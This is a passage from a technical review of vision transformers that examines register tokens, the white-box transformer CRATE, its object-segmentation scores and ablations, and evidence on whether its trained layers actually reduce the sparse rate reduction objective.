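| Large | Ma and colleagues | 55.2 | 52.0 | 64.6 |
| Giant | Ma and colleagues | 47.4 | 61.4 | 50.5 |

Trained registers lower the large model's score in both studies, even though its maps look cleaner with them. The two studies report scores 17 points apart for the same unmodified model, presumably because they processed the images or set the threshold differently.

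In the giant model, trained registers raise the score by 14 points, to well above the large model's. Yet this is the model whose output, in Lappe and Giese's experiment, resembles the register-only version more than the patch-only one. Its map therefore matches the object more closely but is a poor guide to what the last attention step passes on.

Newer remedies have mostly aimed to improve patch features or masks. Ma and colleagues raised the giant model's mask score to 68.3 by blocking attention from patches to [CLS] and removing from the patches' value vectors the directions most associated with [CLS]. They present the mask score as a measure of how interpretable the maps are. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that processing [CLS] and patch tokens differently inside each layer improves local features. Repeating the restricted-attention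 experiment on such models would show whether their maps also represent the output better.

### From a token back to a part of the image

Even when the patch sum matches the output, as in the small DINOv2, a map only identifies tokens, and a token can contain information from elsewhere in the image. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, found that removing outliers doesn't solve this problem. They compared each final patch vector with the [CLS] vector and checked whether the most similar patch lay inside the object's bounding box. In a supervised ViT, it was inside the box for 42.7% of photographs. Registers removed the outliers, but the figure was no higher, at 41.5%. A convolutional network scored 68.4% on an equivalent test.

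Shi and colleagues then ranked the patches of each photograph by this similarity and removed some of them from the input of a supervised base-size ViT. Removing the more similar half did not lower classification accuracy, but removing the least similar 70% reduced it by up to 60%. The tokens that most resembled the model's summary of the image mostly came from background patches that the model didn't need for classification. Information about the object had probably spread to these tokens in earlier layers. The result shows that a token's similarity to the output can be a poor guide to which part of the photograph the output depends on. It doesn't directly measure the error in an attention map, because the patches were ranked by similarity rather than by attention.

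## How is the white-box transformer CRATE built, and how well does it segment?

CRATE, the "coding rate reduction transformer", is a vision transformer whose developers started from a mathematical objective and derived layers that should each improve that objective. Engineers designed the ordinary ViT largely by trial and error, so researchers have to work out afterwards what its attention does. When trained on labelled images, CRATE produces better object masks than a supervised ViT of the same nominal size, but worse ones than DINO. When measured on attention maps, most of the improvement comes from a single constraint on the attention step, which developers can also apply to an ordinary ViT.

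### Coding rate and subspaces

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, start from the idea that a good representation is compact and well organised. They measure compactness by the coding rate, an estimate of how many bits per token it takes to store a set of tokens to within a precision ε. For N tokens of length d, written as the columns of a matrix Z, the rate is

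$$R(Z)=\tfrac12\log\det\left(I+\frac{d}{N\epsilon^2}ZZ^{\top}\right)$$

The determinant grows when the tokens spread out in more directions. Suppose there are two tokens of two numbers each, and ε is 0.1. The rate is 3.83 bits if both tokens are (1, 0), and 6.66 bits if one is (1, 0) and the other is (0, 1).

This formula treats all the tokens as one cloud of points. Yu and colleagues assume instead that the tokens lie near several low-dimensional subspaces, which are flat sets of directions such as a line or a plane in three-dimensional space. For example, patches of fur might lie near one plane and patches of grass near another. A matrix U_k with p columns describes the k-th subspace, and U_kᵀZ gives the tokens' coordinates within it. The cost of storing the tokens by way of all K subspaces is

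$$R^c(Z;U)=\tfrac12\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\det\left(I+\frac{p}{N\epsilon^2}(U_k^{\top}Z)^{\top}(U_k^{\top}Z)\right)$$

The full objective, called sparse rate reduction, is to maximise

$$R(Z)-R^c(Z;U)-\lambda\lVert Z\rVert_0$$

The first term rewards tokens for being spread out as a whole, and the second for being compact within the subspaces. The third penalizes each nonzero entry in Z by λ.

In the small example, let the two subspaces be the horizontal and vertical axes. With one token on each axis, the first two terms give 6.66 − 5.67 = 0.99. With both tokens on the diagonal at about (0.71, 0.71), the same terms give 3.83 − 5.67 = −1.84, because the tokens fit neither subspace. The diagonal tokens also have four nonzero entries in total instead of two. Yu and colleagues want tokens with few nonzero entries. The first two terms can't ensure this, because their values stay the same when the tokens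 and subspaces are rotated together, so the third term is needed.

The objective has no term for objects or positions in the image. Grass can have its own subspace just as a dog can, so the objective might explain why similar patches form groups, but not why the [CLS] token would attend to the dog's group in particular.

### How compression becomes attention

Maximising the objective directly takes too much computation, so each CRATE layer improves it slightly in two steps. Building a network from the successive steps of an optimisation algorithm is called unrolled optimisation.

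The compression step lowers R^c by moving the tokens a little way against its gradient, which is the direction in which R^c rises fastest. With β = p/(Nε²), the gradient is

$$\nabla R^c=\beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}U_kU_k^{\top}Z\left(I+\beta(U_k^{\top}Z)^{\top}(U_k^{\top}Z)\right)^{-1}$$

The matrix inverse is slow to compute, so Yu and colleagues replace it with the start of a series, much as 1/(1 + x) is close to 1 − x when x is small. The remaining expression contains (U_kᵀZ)ᵀ(U_kᵀZ), the dot products between every pair of tokens as seen within the subspace. A token should be compressed only together with others from its own subspace, so they pass these dot products through a softmax, which turns them into rough membership weights. For one subspace, this gives

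$$\mathrm{SSA}(Z\mid U_k)=(U_k^{\top}Z)\,\mathrm{softmax}\left((U_k^{\top}Z)^{\top}(U_k^{\top}Z)\right)$$

This is the attention formula with one change. An ordinary head has separate learned matrices for its queries, keys and values, whereas here U_k produces all three. Each subspace therefore plays the role of an attention head. The layer maps the heads' outputs back to the full token length and adds them to the tokens:

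$$Z^{\ell+1/2}=Z^{\ell}+\beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}U_k\,\mathrm{SSA}(Z^{\ell}\mid U_k)$$

Compression pulls tokens that are alike within a subspace towards a shared average. If patches of the same animal begin somewhat alike, repeated compression should make them more alike, which is a reason to expect this design to segment images.

The derivation is approximate. The series approximates the inverse well only when the dot products, multiplied by β, are small. At x = 0.1, for example, 1/(1 + x) is 0.91 and 1 − x is 0.90, but at x = 2 they are 0.33 and −1. The softmax is also a modelling choice that doesn't follow from the gradient. So the derivation doesn't prove that a trained layer lowers the coding rate, and this has to be measured.

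Sharing one matrix also changes what an attention map shows. In an ordinary ViT, a patch can get a high weight whatever its value vector contains, because the weights and values come from different matrices. In CRATE, the score is the dot product of the patch's value vector and that of [CLS]. Suppose a head gives [CLS] the vector (2, 0), a dog patch (1, 0) and a grass patch (0, 3). The scores are 2 and 0, so the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, leaving out the attention of [CLS] to itself. The dog patch is brighter on the map because its vector points the same way as the [CLS] vector. The map is still incomplete, because the grass patch adds (0, 0.36) to the result in a direction that the scores don't measure.

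### The sparsifying step

The second step deals with the other two terms of the objective, which ask for tokens that are spread out but have few nonzero entries. Yu and colleagues introduce a learned square matrix D, called a dictionary, whose columns are patterns. They then look for a way to write each token as a sum of only a few patterns. If the patterns are nearly at right angles to one another, rewriting the tokens in this way hardly changes the coding rate R, so the step can concentrate on sparsity. The problem to solve is

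$$\min_{A\ge 0}\;\lambda\lVert A\rVert_1+\tfrac12\lVert Z^{\ell+1/2}-DA\rVert_F^2$$

where A holds the amounts of each pattern. The first term is the sum of those amounts, which stands in for the count of nonzero entries because it is easier to minimise. The second is the squared error of the reconstruction.

CRATE takes a single step towards the solution with a standard method, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA):

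$$Z^{\ell+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(Z^{\ell+1/2}+\eta D^{\top}(Z^{\ell+1/2}-DZ^{\ell+1/2})-\eta\lambda\mathbf 1\right)$$

The middle term corrects the reconstruction error, with η as the step size. The last term subtracts a small constant from every entry, and the ReLU function then sets any negative entries to zero. In the simplest case, where D is the identity matrix, the correction is zero. In that case, with η and λ both at their usual value of 0.1, the token (0.50, 0.005, −0.30) becomes (0.49, 0, 0). This step replaces the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the small network that follows attention in a ViT.

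### The network that was actually trained

Each layer of CRATE has its own subspaces and dictionary, which the model learns from labels in the same way as a supervised ViT learns its matrices. The sparse rate reduction objective determines the form of each layer, but the training loss doesn't include it and rewards only correct labels.

The networks also depart from the derivation in how they map the heads' outputs back to the full token length. The derivation uses the factor β[U₁, …, U_K], but in a longer paper with the same main title, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) explain that they replaced it with a separate learned matrix because this made training much faster. The base-size CRATE reaches 70.8% accuracy on ImageNet with the learned matrix and 63.3% with the derived one. The code in the segmentation paper also uses a learned output matrix, although the paper's formula shows the derived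 version.

CRATE is small because it shares matrices. A CRATE layer has three d × d matrices (the subspaces, the output matrix and the dictionary), whereas a ViT layer has the equivalent of twelve. The base-size CRATE has 22.8 million parameters, compared with 86.5 million for the base-size ViT. A small ViT with about as many parameters as the base-size CRATE, 22 million, scores 72.4% on ImageNet, slightly above CRATE's 70.8%. The gap is wider between models of the same nominal size. After training on a larger set of images, the base-size models with 8-pixel patches score 79.5% for CRATE and 85.8% for the ViT.

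### Segmentation scores

To test whether segmentation emerges without self-supervision, Yu and colleagues trained CRATE and ordinary ViTs as classifiers on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images in 21,841 classes. Both used 8-pixel patches and the same optimiser and number of training steps. The researchers then compared them with ViTs trained with DINO.

Two methods were used to test CRATE's segmentation. The first thresholds [CLS] attention maps and compares the resulting masks with the outlines in 1,449 PASCAL VOC12 images. The second, MaskCut, makes the same kind of cut as TokenCut on patch features, then removes the patches it has found and repeats the process to look for up to three objects. The MaskCut test used 5,000 photographs from COCO.

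COCO's standard score is average precision (AP), which combines the share of predicted masks that are correct with the share of true objects that are found. A mask counts as correct if its IoU with a true mask exceeds a threshold, and AP averages the result over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Detection AP uses boxes instead of masks, and both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Training | VOC12 mIoU | COCO segmentation AP | COCO detection AP |
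|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-S/8 | Supervised | 23.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| CRATE-B/8 | Supervised | 23.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| ViT-S/8 | Supervised | 14.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/8 | Supervised | 19.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ViT-S/8 | DINO | 27.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| ViT-B/8 | DINO | 27.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

CRATE scores higher than the supervised ViT but lower than DINO on every measure. On attention maps, the small CRATE closes about three quarters of the gap between the small supervised ViT and the small DINO ViT. Its lead over the supervised ViT shrinks from 9.8 points for the small models to 4.4 for the base-size ones, because the supervised ViT improves with size and CRATE doesn't.

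The AP scores are all very low, partly because MaskCut proposes at most three objects per photograph and COCO photographs often contain more. At the most lenient threshold, an IoU of 0.5, the small CRATE reaches a segmentation AP of 1.8, compared with 4.0 for DINO.

The supervised ViT-S/8's score of 0.0 shows that MaskCut can't extract objects from this model's patch features, but the features may still contain information about objects. A supervised model of the same size and patch size came close to DINO on the DAVIS video test. MaskCut uses a fixed similarity threshold of 0.15 for all models, and a graph-cutting method can fail when something other than objects dominates the similarities between features, as happened with DINOv3.

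In the longer paper, Yu and colleagues also trained a base-size CRATE with DINO's method. Its segmentation AP was 1.0, the same as with supervised training, although its detection AP rose from 1.3 to 1.6. In the base-size ViT, switching from supervised training to DINO's raises segmentation AP from 0.4 to 1.8. So DINO's training doesn't seem to add to the segmentation benefit of CRATE's design, at least in this experiment. But the researchers had the resources for only 100 epochs of training, compared with 400 to 800 for the official DINO models, and a longer run might have done better.

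### Which part of CRATE improves the masks?

CRATE differs from a ViT in its attention step and the step after it. Yu and colleagues therefore trained two hybrids, each with one of these components from CRATE and the other from the ViT. All four models are small and use 8-pixel patches. The accuracy figures come from the longer paper and are for ImageNet classification after further training.

| Attention | Second step | VOC12 mIoU | COCO detection AP | ImageNet accuracy |
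|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE | ISTA | 23.9 | 0.8 | 74.2 |
| CRATE | MLP | 22.0 | 0.2 | 79.2 |
| ViT | ISTA | 18.4 | 0.0 | 77.8 |
| ViT | MLP | 14.1 | 0.0 | 80.9 |

CRATE's attention step improves the VOC12 masks more than its second step does. Replacing the ViT's attention with CRATE's adds 7.9 points when the second step is an MLP and 5.5 when it is ISTA. Replacing the MLP with ISTA adds 4.3 points with the ViT's attention and 1.9 with CRATE's. The researchers also report clear segmentations in the attention maps of every variant that uses CRATE's attention.

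CRATE's output matrix is free in practice, so its attention is ordinary attention with one matrix shared by queries, keys and values. The hybrid in the second row is a ViT with that single constraint, apart from details such as where the residual connection branches off. It scores only 1.9 points below the full CRATE on masks, and its accuracy is 1.7 points below the ViT's, compared with 6.7 points below for the full CRATE.

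Yu and colleagues say the improvement demonstrates "the effectiveness of the white-box design". Their derivation led them to the shared matrix, so the result is some evidence for the derivation. But people can arrive at the same constraint without the coding rate. As the researchers mention, Geoffrey Hinton suggested in 2021 that the three matrices should be equal, in a proposal about how a network could represent parts and wholes. The hybrid's masks are evidence that sharing the matrix helps, whatever the reason for sharing it.

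Another plausible explanation doesn't involve compression. With a shared matrix, attention scores measure how similar two tokens are, so a map highlights patches that resemble [CLS] in the head's subspace. In a supervised model, [CLS] learns to represent the main object's class, and that object's patches may well resemble it most. An ordinary head can learn relationships between queries and keys that have little to do with resemblance. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by measuring masks from models that share only the query and key matrices, or that keep the derived output matrix.

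The COCO results are better evidence for the complete design, because neither component alone raises AP much and only the full CRATE reaches 0.8. MaskCut uses similarities between patches instead of [CLS] attention, so the sparsifying step may matter more for grouping patches than for the attention map. Alternatively, the step may only produce similarities that suit the fixed threshold of 0.15, since ReLU makes every entry of a layer's output zero or positive. Trying several thresholds for each model would test this.

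### Two detection scores for the same model

The small CRATE has a detection AP of 1.1 in the main comparison and 0.8 in the comparison of hybrids. Yu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it is likely related to the conditional random field that MaskCut normally applies as its last step, to smooth the edges of masks and discard implausible ones. They write in an appendix that they removed this step "when comparing different model variants", referring to the main comparison.

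The remark fits the comparison of hybrids better, because that table describes its models as variants of CRATE. That table also has the lower scores, and leaving out a clean-up step would normally lower a score. So the appendix probably refers to the wrong table. A separate plot of the small CRATE's detection AP during training has an axis that ends at about 0.8, which suggests that the researchers skipped the clean-up there too. If this is right, post-processing accounts for 0.3 of the 1.1 points, and scores from the two tables shouldn't be mixed.

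### How the read-out affects the comparison

The figure comparing CRATE's masks with the supervised ViT's shows the best head for each model. The scoring rule is even more generous. According to the formula in the appendix, for each kind of object in an image, Yu and colleagues used the head whose mask had the highest IoU with the hand-drawn outline.

The rule applies to all the models, but it may favor those with more heads, because they have more chances of a good match. The longer paper lists twelve heads for the small CRATE, whereas a standard small ViT has six. The segmentation paper is ambiguous about CRATE's head count, since two of its figure captions refer to "all 6 heads" of a layer in CRATE-S/8. The base-size CRATE and ViT have twelve heads each, and CRATE's advantage is less than half as large at that size as it is between the small models. Unequal numbers of heads could therefore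 explain some of the gap between the small models. Reporting the average score across heads, or choosing one head per model on separate images, would show whether they do.

The threshold also differs from DINO's. Caron and colleagues kept the patches that together held 60% of the attention weight, so a concentrated map gave a small mask. The CRATE appendix describes setting the top 60% of a map's *entries* to one. If this description is literal, every mask covers 60% of the image, however concentrated the attention is. For an object that fills a tenth of the image, a random mask of that size has an IoU of about 9%, and even a mask based on a perfect ranking of the patches can't exceed 17%. For an object that fills a quarter, the limit is 42%. The scores would therefore fall in a narrow range that depends heavily on object size.

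For this reason, or because of other differences in the procedure, the two papers' scores are on different scales. DINO's ViT-S/8 scores 27.0 in the CRATE paper and 44.7 in the original DINO paper, and its supervised counterpart scores 14.1 and 23.7. Under the same rule, CRATE scores 23.9, almost ten points more than the supervised ViT. Comparing CRATE's score with the 23.7 from the DINO paper would hide this improvement.

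The choice of layers is less fair to the supervised ViT, whose attention masks get worse in its late layers. The appendix pictures show CRATE's attention from the second-to-last layer but the ViT's from the last. The scores in the tables seem to use the last layer for every model, which is consistent but still measures the supervised ViT where its maps are poor.

Yu and colleagues use MaskCut to compare the patch features of layers 7 to 12. In their plot, the base-size CRATE's segmentation AP rises with depth, while the ViT's improves only slightly. They had predicted CRATE's rise because each of its layers is supposed to compress the tokens further. The result supports the theory, but the test was not very demanding, since many networks develop more object-related features in deeper layers.

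The CRATE paper's most important omission is a score for an untrained network of either architecture, which the original DINO experiment included. Without one, it isn't clear how far 23.9, or even 14.1, is above chance. An untrained CRATE would be especially informative because its attention measures similarity from the start, and patches of the same colour or texture may already resemble one another. The paper does include a picture of an untrained CRATE's features, in which the object is not yet separated as it is later in training, but a single picture can't replace a baseline score.

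### Heads for legs and ears

Yu and colleagues also report that individual heads highlight parts of animals. They ran a photograph of a horse through the network, looked at the attention maps of the second-to-last layer and chose four heads that seemed meaningful. They labelled these "legs", "body", "face" and "ear", then showed the same heads' maps for other animals. The "legs" head also highlighted the legs of those animals.

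Showing how the heads respond to new photographs is better than labelling them from the horse alone. But the researchers chose the heads by eye and showed selected images, without counting how often each head highlighted its part. They also didn't report how many heads in a supervised ViT would look just as convincing by eye. They could have scored each head on each part using a dataset with part outlines, such as PartImageNet, which Walmer and colleagues used. A head that responds to anything thin and vertical near the bottom of a photograph would also look like a "legs" head on pictures of standing animals. Testing the head on photographs of table legs, or of animals lying down, could distinguish the two.

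Another of the paper's experiments shows why labeling heads from a few clean photographs can mislead. The researchers added increasing noise to an image and displayed all the heads in layer 10 of the small CRATE. Two heads that followed edges changed little as the noise increased. Another head highlighted the texture of a door in the clean image, so someone who had seen only that image might have called it a texture head. As noise covered more of the image, the head shifted to edges, and its map eventually included a tree.

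The colour pictures of CRATE's patch features have a similar limitation, because part of their clean outline comes from the read-out. Yu and colleagues found the directions in which the features of several images of one class varied most. They removed the background by thresholding the strongest direction, then displayed three of the directions as red, green and blue. In one example, red corresponds to a horse's leg. CRATE's pictures are still more orderly than the supervised ViT's after the same processing.

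### Was CRATE the first?

Yu and colleagues call CRATE the "first supervised vision model with emergent segmentation properties". Earlier work contradicts this unless "emergent segmentation" has a narrow meaning. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), Muzammal Naseer and colleagues reported object masks from ViTs trained with class labels but no object outlines, and encouraged to rely on shape. Their training was less plain than CRATE's because it used images with altered textures. In 2022, Walmer and colleagues also found better masks in the earlier layers of an ordinary supervised classifier.

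A more defensible claim is that CRATE's late attention maps outline objects after ordinary supervised training, while a standard ViT's mostly don't. This is still useful because it shows that a change in architecture can keep the outlines visible in the layers where supervised ViTs normally lose them, without DINO's training method.

Later white-box models have focused on the accuracy gap. According to Yu and colleagues, a 2024 follow-up by Yang and colleagues closed much of it on some vision tasks. The follow-up's model, CRATE-α, modifies the sparsifying step. Yang and colleagues also report that larger versions of CRATE-α produce better object masks without supervision, whereas the original CRATE's mask score on VOC12 was slightly lower for the base-size model than for the small one.

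## Do trained CRATE layers do what their derivation says?

Each CRATE layer is derived as a step that improves a known objective. If trained layers do improve it, and if improving it groups patches by object, then CRATE's object masks have an explanation that an ordinary ViT's masks lack. The evidence for both conditions is weak. The attention step as implemented can raise the quantity it was designed to lower, and two sets of measurements conflict on whether training helps. The objective can also favour arrangements of patches that a similarity-based read-out could not segment.

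### From a design to an explanation

Yu and colleagues call the whole network interpretable. Extending that description to the masks requires arguing that each layer improves the sparse rate reduction objective, that this improvement gathers patches with similar content into the same subspace, and that the read-out finds an object because its patches share a subspace.

If every step held, the masks would support the claim of mechanism as well as the claim of presence. The derivation alone can't establish that the steps hold, because it explains where the formula for a layer comes from, not which matrices training puts into it. A CRATE with random matrices has the same derivation as a trained one.

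### The layer-by-layer measurements

Yu and colleagues tested the first step of the argument themselves on 1,000 ImageNet images. At each layer, they measured the coding rate within the subspaces (R^c) after the attention step and the share of nonzero entries after the sparsifying step. In the small CRATE, both usually fell from one layer to the next. The share of nonzero entries rose in the last layer, which they attribute to the linear classifier that follows it. Other model sizes behaved similarly. Untrained models reduced both quantities much less effectively than trained ones.

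In their longer paper, Yu and colleagues applied the same test to ordinary ViTs and found no comparable improvement. They also checked the derivation's assumption that the subspaces of different heads are nearly at right angles. This held approximately in a trained model, especially in later layers.

These results match the theory's predictions, but they don't show that the attention step does the compressing. Each layer has its own subspace matrices, so the way R^c is measured changes along with the tokens. Suppose two tokens have the coordinates 1 and −1 in a one-dimensional subspace, and β is 1. Then R^c is ½ log₂(1 + 1 + 1), or 0.79 bits. If the next layer's matrix is half as long, the coordinates become 0.5 and −0.5 and R^c falls to 0.29 bits, even though the tokens are the same. CRATE's published code doesn't fix the length of these matrices. A direct test would measure R^c before and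 after one attention step, using the same matrices both times.

The measurements also leave out R, the coding rate of all the tokens together, which the objective is supposed to keep high. Shrinking every token towards zero would lower R^c, but it would lower R too. A network could therefore improve both measured quantities while the full objective got worse.

The comparison with ViTs is also difficult because the sparse rate reduction objective isn't properly defined for a network whose queries, keys and values come from separate matrices, as Hu, Zou and Xu (2024) point out in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*. Any score for a ViT therefore depends on which matrices are chosen to represent the subspaces.

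### The term that the attention step leaves out

Hu and colleagues examined the attention step directly. Their argument starts by writing R^c as a sum of logarithms,

$$R^c=\tfrac12\sum_{k}\sum_{i}\log\mu_i^k$$

where the μ's are the eigenvalues of the matrix inside the determinant for each subspace k. An eigenvalue is 1 if the tokens have no spread in some direction, and it grows with their spread. Lowering R^c means lowering the eigenvalues.

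For a single eigenvalue, the series that replaced the matrix inverse in CRATE's derivation amounts to the approximation

$$\log\mu\approx(\mu-1)-\tfrac12(\mu-1)^2$$

The first-order term, μ − 1, produces a part of the update that shrinks the tokens, and the second-order term produces the part that became attention. The implemented layer adds the attention output to the tokens but omits the shrinking.

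A step that minimises a function moves against its slope, so the slopes show the consequence. The table lists the slopes for two eigenvalues, without the common factor of ½.

| Function | Slope at μ = 1.5 | Slope at μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact logarithm | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Both terms of the series | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Second-order term alone | −0.50 | −2.00 |

At an eigenvalue of 1.5, the exact slope is positive, so a minimising step lowers the eigenvalue. The second-order term alone has a negative slope there, so a minimising step raises the eigenvalue instead, as it does for every eigenvalue above 1. Keeping both terms gives the right direction only up to an eigenvalue of 2.

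The 2023 derivation does keep the shrinking. It multiplies the tokens by 1 − κβ, where κ is the step size, before adding the attention output. Yu and colleagues dropped this factor when they assembled the full layer, which made the layer look like ordinary attention with a residual connection.

The two tokens from the earlier example show the difference. For the token at 1, the softmax gives that token a weight of 0.88 and the token at −1 a weight of 0.12, so the weighted average is 0.76. With κ = 0.5, the derived step moves the token to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.88. The other token moves to −0.88, and R^c falls from 0.79 to 0.68 bits. Without shrinking the token by the first factor of 0.5, the step moves it to 1 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 1.38. The other token moves to −1.38, and R^c rises to 1.13 bits.

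### A test with random tokens

Hu and colleagues confirmed the problem in a simplified network of twelve attention steps without the sparsifying step, using random tokens and random subspaces at right angles to one another. They measured R^c before and after each step with the same matrices and found that it rose every time.

They then varied the update. Following the exact gradient lowered R^c across the layers, as it should. Using only the second-order term raised it, with or without the softmax. But R^c also rose when they restored the first-order term and left out the softmax. This can happen because the two-term series fails once eigenvalues exceed 2, as the slopes in the table show. The missing first-order term is therefore only part of the problem, since the series also approximates the inverse poorly for tokens with a large spread.

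The experiment tested five updates, but none combined the first-order term with the softmax, as the update derived in 2023 does. The results therefore show that the implemented formula doesn't reliably compress, but not whether the derived formula does.

Much of the rise may also come from the tokens getting longer. Each head in this experiment has 64 dimensions. If the random numbers had a variance of 1, which the paper does not specify, a token's dot product with itself would be around 64, while its dot products with other tokens would mostly lie between −16 and 16. The softmax would then make each token attend almost entirely to itself, and adding the result to the token would roughly double its length. R^c would rise even though the arrangement of the tokens had hardly changed.

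The real CRATE normalises the tokens before each attention step and each sparsifying step, which could undo much of the growth. Adding half of an average to a token gives the same direction as blending two thirds of the token with one third of the average, so the implemented step may still pull similar tokens together once normalisation resets their lengths. Measuring R^c after the normalisation would show whether it does. The result for random tokens is a strong objection to calling the implemented formula a descent step, but weaker evidence about how a trained network arranges its patches.

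### What happens during training

Hu and colleagues also trained complete networks with both steps, using the size called CRATE-Tiny and the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tracked one number that combines all three parts of the objective,

$$\lambda\lVert Z\rVert_0+R^c(Z;U)-R(Z)$$

which is lower when the objective is better. Before training, it fell almost steadily over the first nine layers and rose over the remaining ones. As training went on, it increased at nearly every layer. The only exceptions were in the last few layers of one variant.

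This seems to contradict the earlier measurements, though the two studies differ in several ways.

| | Yu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 |
| Quantity | R^c and nonzero entries, separately | All three terms combined |
| Untrained networks | Little improvement with depth | Improvement over about nine layers |
| Effect of training | Better | Worse at nearly every layer |

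Both studies could be right. If training lowered R^c by 10 and R by 15, the first study's measure would improve and the second's would worsen by 5. The count of nonzero entries may also dominate the combined measure. Each token has 384 entries, so with λ = 0.1 the count can add up to 38 per token, and a change in sparsity could hide a change in how the tokens are grouped. Plotting the three terms separately for the same models would show why the studies disagree.

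Hu and colleagues suggest that an untrained network compresses too much and discards useful information, which training then restores. If so, learning to classify works partly against the objective. That makes it harder to explain the masks by the objective, because the object becomes clearer in pictures of CRATE's features during training while the objective, at least in the CIFAR networks, gets worse.

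### Different layers, similar curves

The learned output matrix also departs from the derivation. In the derivation, each head writes its result back into the subspace it read from, but a learned matrix can write the result anywhere. If a head averages the dog patches along one direction and the output matrix sends that average to another direction, the step doesn't compress the patches along the original one.

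Hu and colleagues compared several versions of this matrix. The table gives the classification accuracy of each, in percent.

| Output matrix | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Derived (CRATE-C) | 76.9 | 43.4 |
| Derived, with the sign reversed (CRATE-N) | 81.5 | 55.1 |
| Random and fixed | 80.7 | – |
| Identity | 83.2 | – |
| Derived, but transposed (CRATE-T) | 85.5 | 60.6 |
| Learned (CRATE) | 86.7 | 62.4 |

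CRATE-N subtracts the attention output instead of adding it, which should lower R^c. It classifies better than CRATE-C, and Hu and colleagues count this in favour of the objective. But a model with a random matrix classifies nearly as well as CRATE-N, and one with an identity matrix classifies better. The derivation doesn't justify either choice, nor does it justify transposing the matrix.

As with the other half of the layer, a version of the sparsifying step closer to the mathematics classified less well. Yu and colleagues derived an alternative step more rigorously, and with it the base-size CRATE's ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.8% to 68.6%.

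The combined measure behaved similarly in CRATE and its C, N and T variants, which is a more serious problem for the argument. CRATE-C and CRATE-N apply their attention output in opposite directions, so the improvement before training can't be evidence that attention compresses the tokens. Hu and colleagues suspect that the ReLU function in the sparsifying step is responsible. This is plausible, because setting negative entries to zero makes tokens sparser and shorter, whatever the patches contain.

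### Does a better objective mean better groups?

Even if every layer improved the objective, the masks would not necessarily follow, because the objective rewards tokens for sharing a subspace, not for being alike. Yu and colleagues emphasise that features should stay diverse within their subspace and not collapse to single points.

Suppose there are two dog patches and two grass patches, each with four numbers. The first two numbers make up the dog subspace, and the last two make up the grass subspace. If patches of the same kind are identical, with both dog patches at (1, 0, 0, 0) and both grass patches at (0, 0, 1, 0), then R − R^c is 0.99 bits at ε = 0.1. If they are spread out, with dog patches at (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) and grass patches at (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), it is 1.97 bits. Both arrangements are equally sparse, so the objective is higher for the spread-out one.

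MaskCut would fail on that arrangement because it compares patches by summing their dot products across all the subspaces. The two dog patches have a dot product of 0, the same as a dog patch and a grass patch. A [CLS] attention map could still outline the dog if the [CLS] token lay between the two dog patches in the dog subspace, but the objective doesn't require that.

The compression step alone pulls similar tokens together, and CRATE's masks may well depend on this. If so, the explanation for the masks rests on the attention formula, not the whole objective. The derivation also assumes that the tokens already lie near the subspaces, so it explains how a layer might refine an existing grouping better than it explains how the first layers would find one in an image.

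### Evidence for the objective, and later derivations

The objective does seem relevant to how these networks perform. Hu and colleagues trained 64 networks with different settings and compared the combined measure with the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's loss on new images and on its training images. Among the networks of width 384, the rank correlation was 0.445, which means that the measure ordered about 72% of pairs of networks correctly. This was the highest correlation among the 23 measures they compared, although a measure based on classification margins came close at 0.415.

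They describe the relationship as causal, but a correlation can't establish that. Adding the measure to the training loss is a better test, and the effects were small. When the extra loss applied to the last layer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 76.9% to 77.6% for CRATE-C and from 86.7% to 86.8% for the standard CRATE. When it applied to a randomly chosen layer at each step, the standard CRATE's accuracy fell to 85.4%. None of these experiments measured segmentation.

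Yu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had made the simplest possible design choices for CRATE and that others could refine the approximations. But the claim about the layers has since become stronger. The 2023 paper reported that compression and sparsity improved "in most cases", whereas *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a book that presents CRATE again, states that each layer "consistently decreases" the measures of both. The book's claim and the 2023 measurements concern only those two quantities, not the full objective.

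Other researchers have changed the derivation. *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (2025) treats each layer as a step that removes noise from tokens near a set of subspaces, with no separate sparsifying step. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) derives another attention-only network from ADMM, a standard algorithm that splits an optimisation problem into easier parts. It also describes the Token Statistics Transformer, which was derived from a different form of the coding-rate objective and uses a kind of attention that needs less computation. These designs may avoid the problem of CRATE's missing term, but they are different networks, so they can't explain CRATE's masks, and each needs its own before-and-after measurements.

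### An experiment that would link the objective to the masks

The easiest test would compare the masks of CRATE-C and CRATE-N. The two variants have the same number of parameters and compute attention weights the same way, but apply the result with opposite signs. If compression produces the masks, the variant that lowers R^c more should segment better, where R^c is measured with the same matrices before and after each step.

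A stronger test would control the objective directly. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) adds training constraints that force successive layers to reduce the loss. Researchers could apply the same idea to sparse rate reduction by training several copies of CRATE on the same images and varying how much each layer must improve the objective. They would then score the masks with a read-out chosen in advance and compare copies with similar classification accuracy. As a control, they could train other copies with constraints on sparsity alone, which would show whether any improvement in the masks came from compression or just from more zeros.

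If the masks improved steadily as the constraint on the full objective tightened, but not in the control, the objective would explain at least part of the segmentation. If the masks stayed the same, the matrix shared between queries, keys and values would be the better explanation, and that explanation doesn't involve compression.

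## Does the model use the object grouping it contains?

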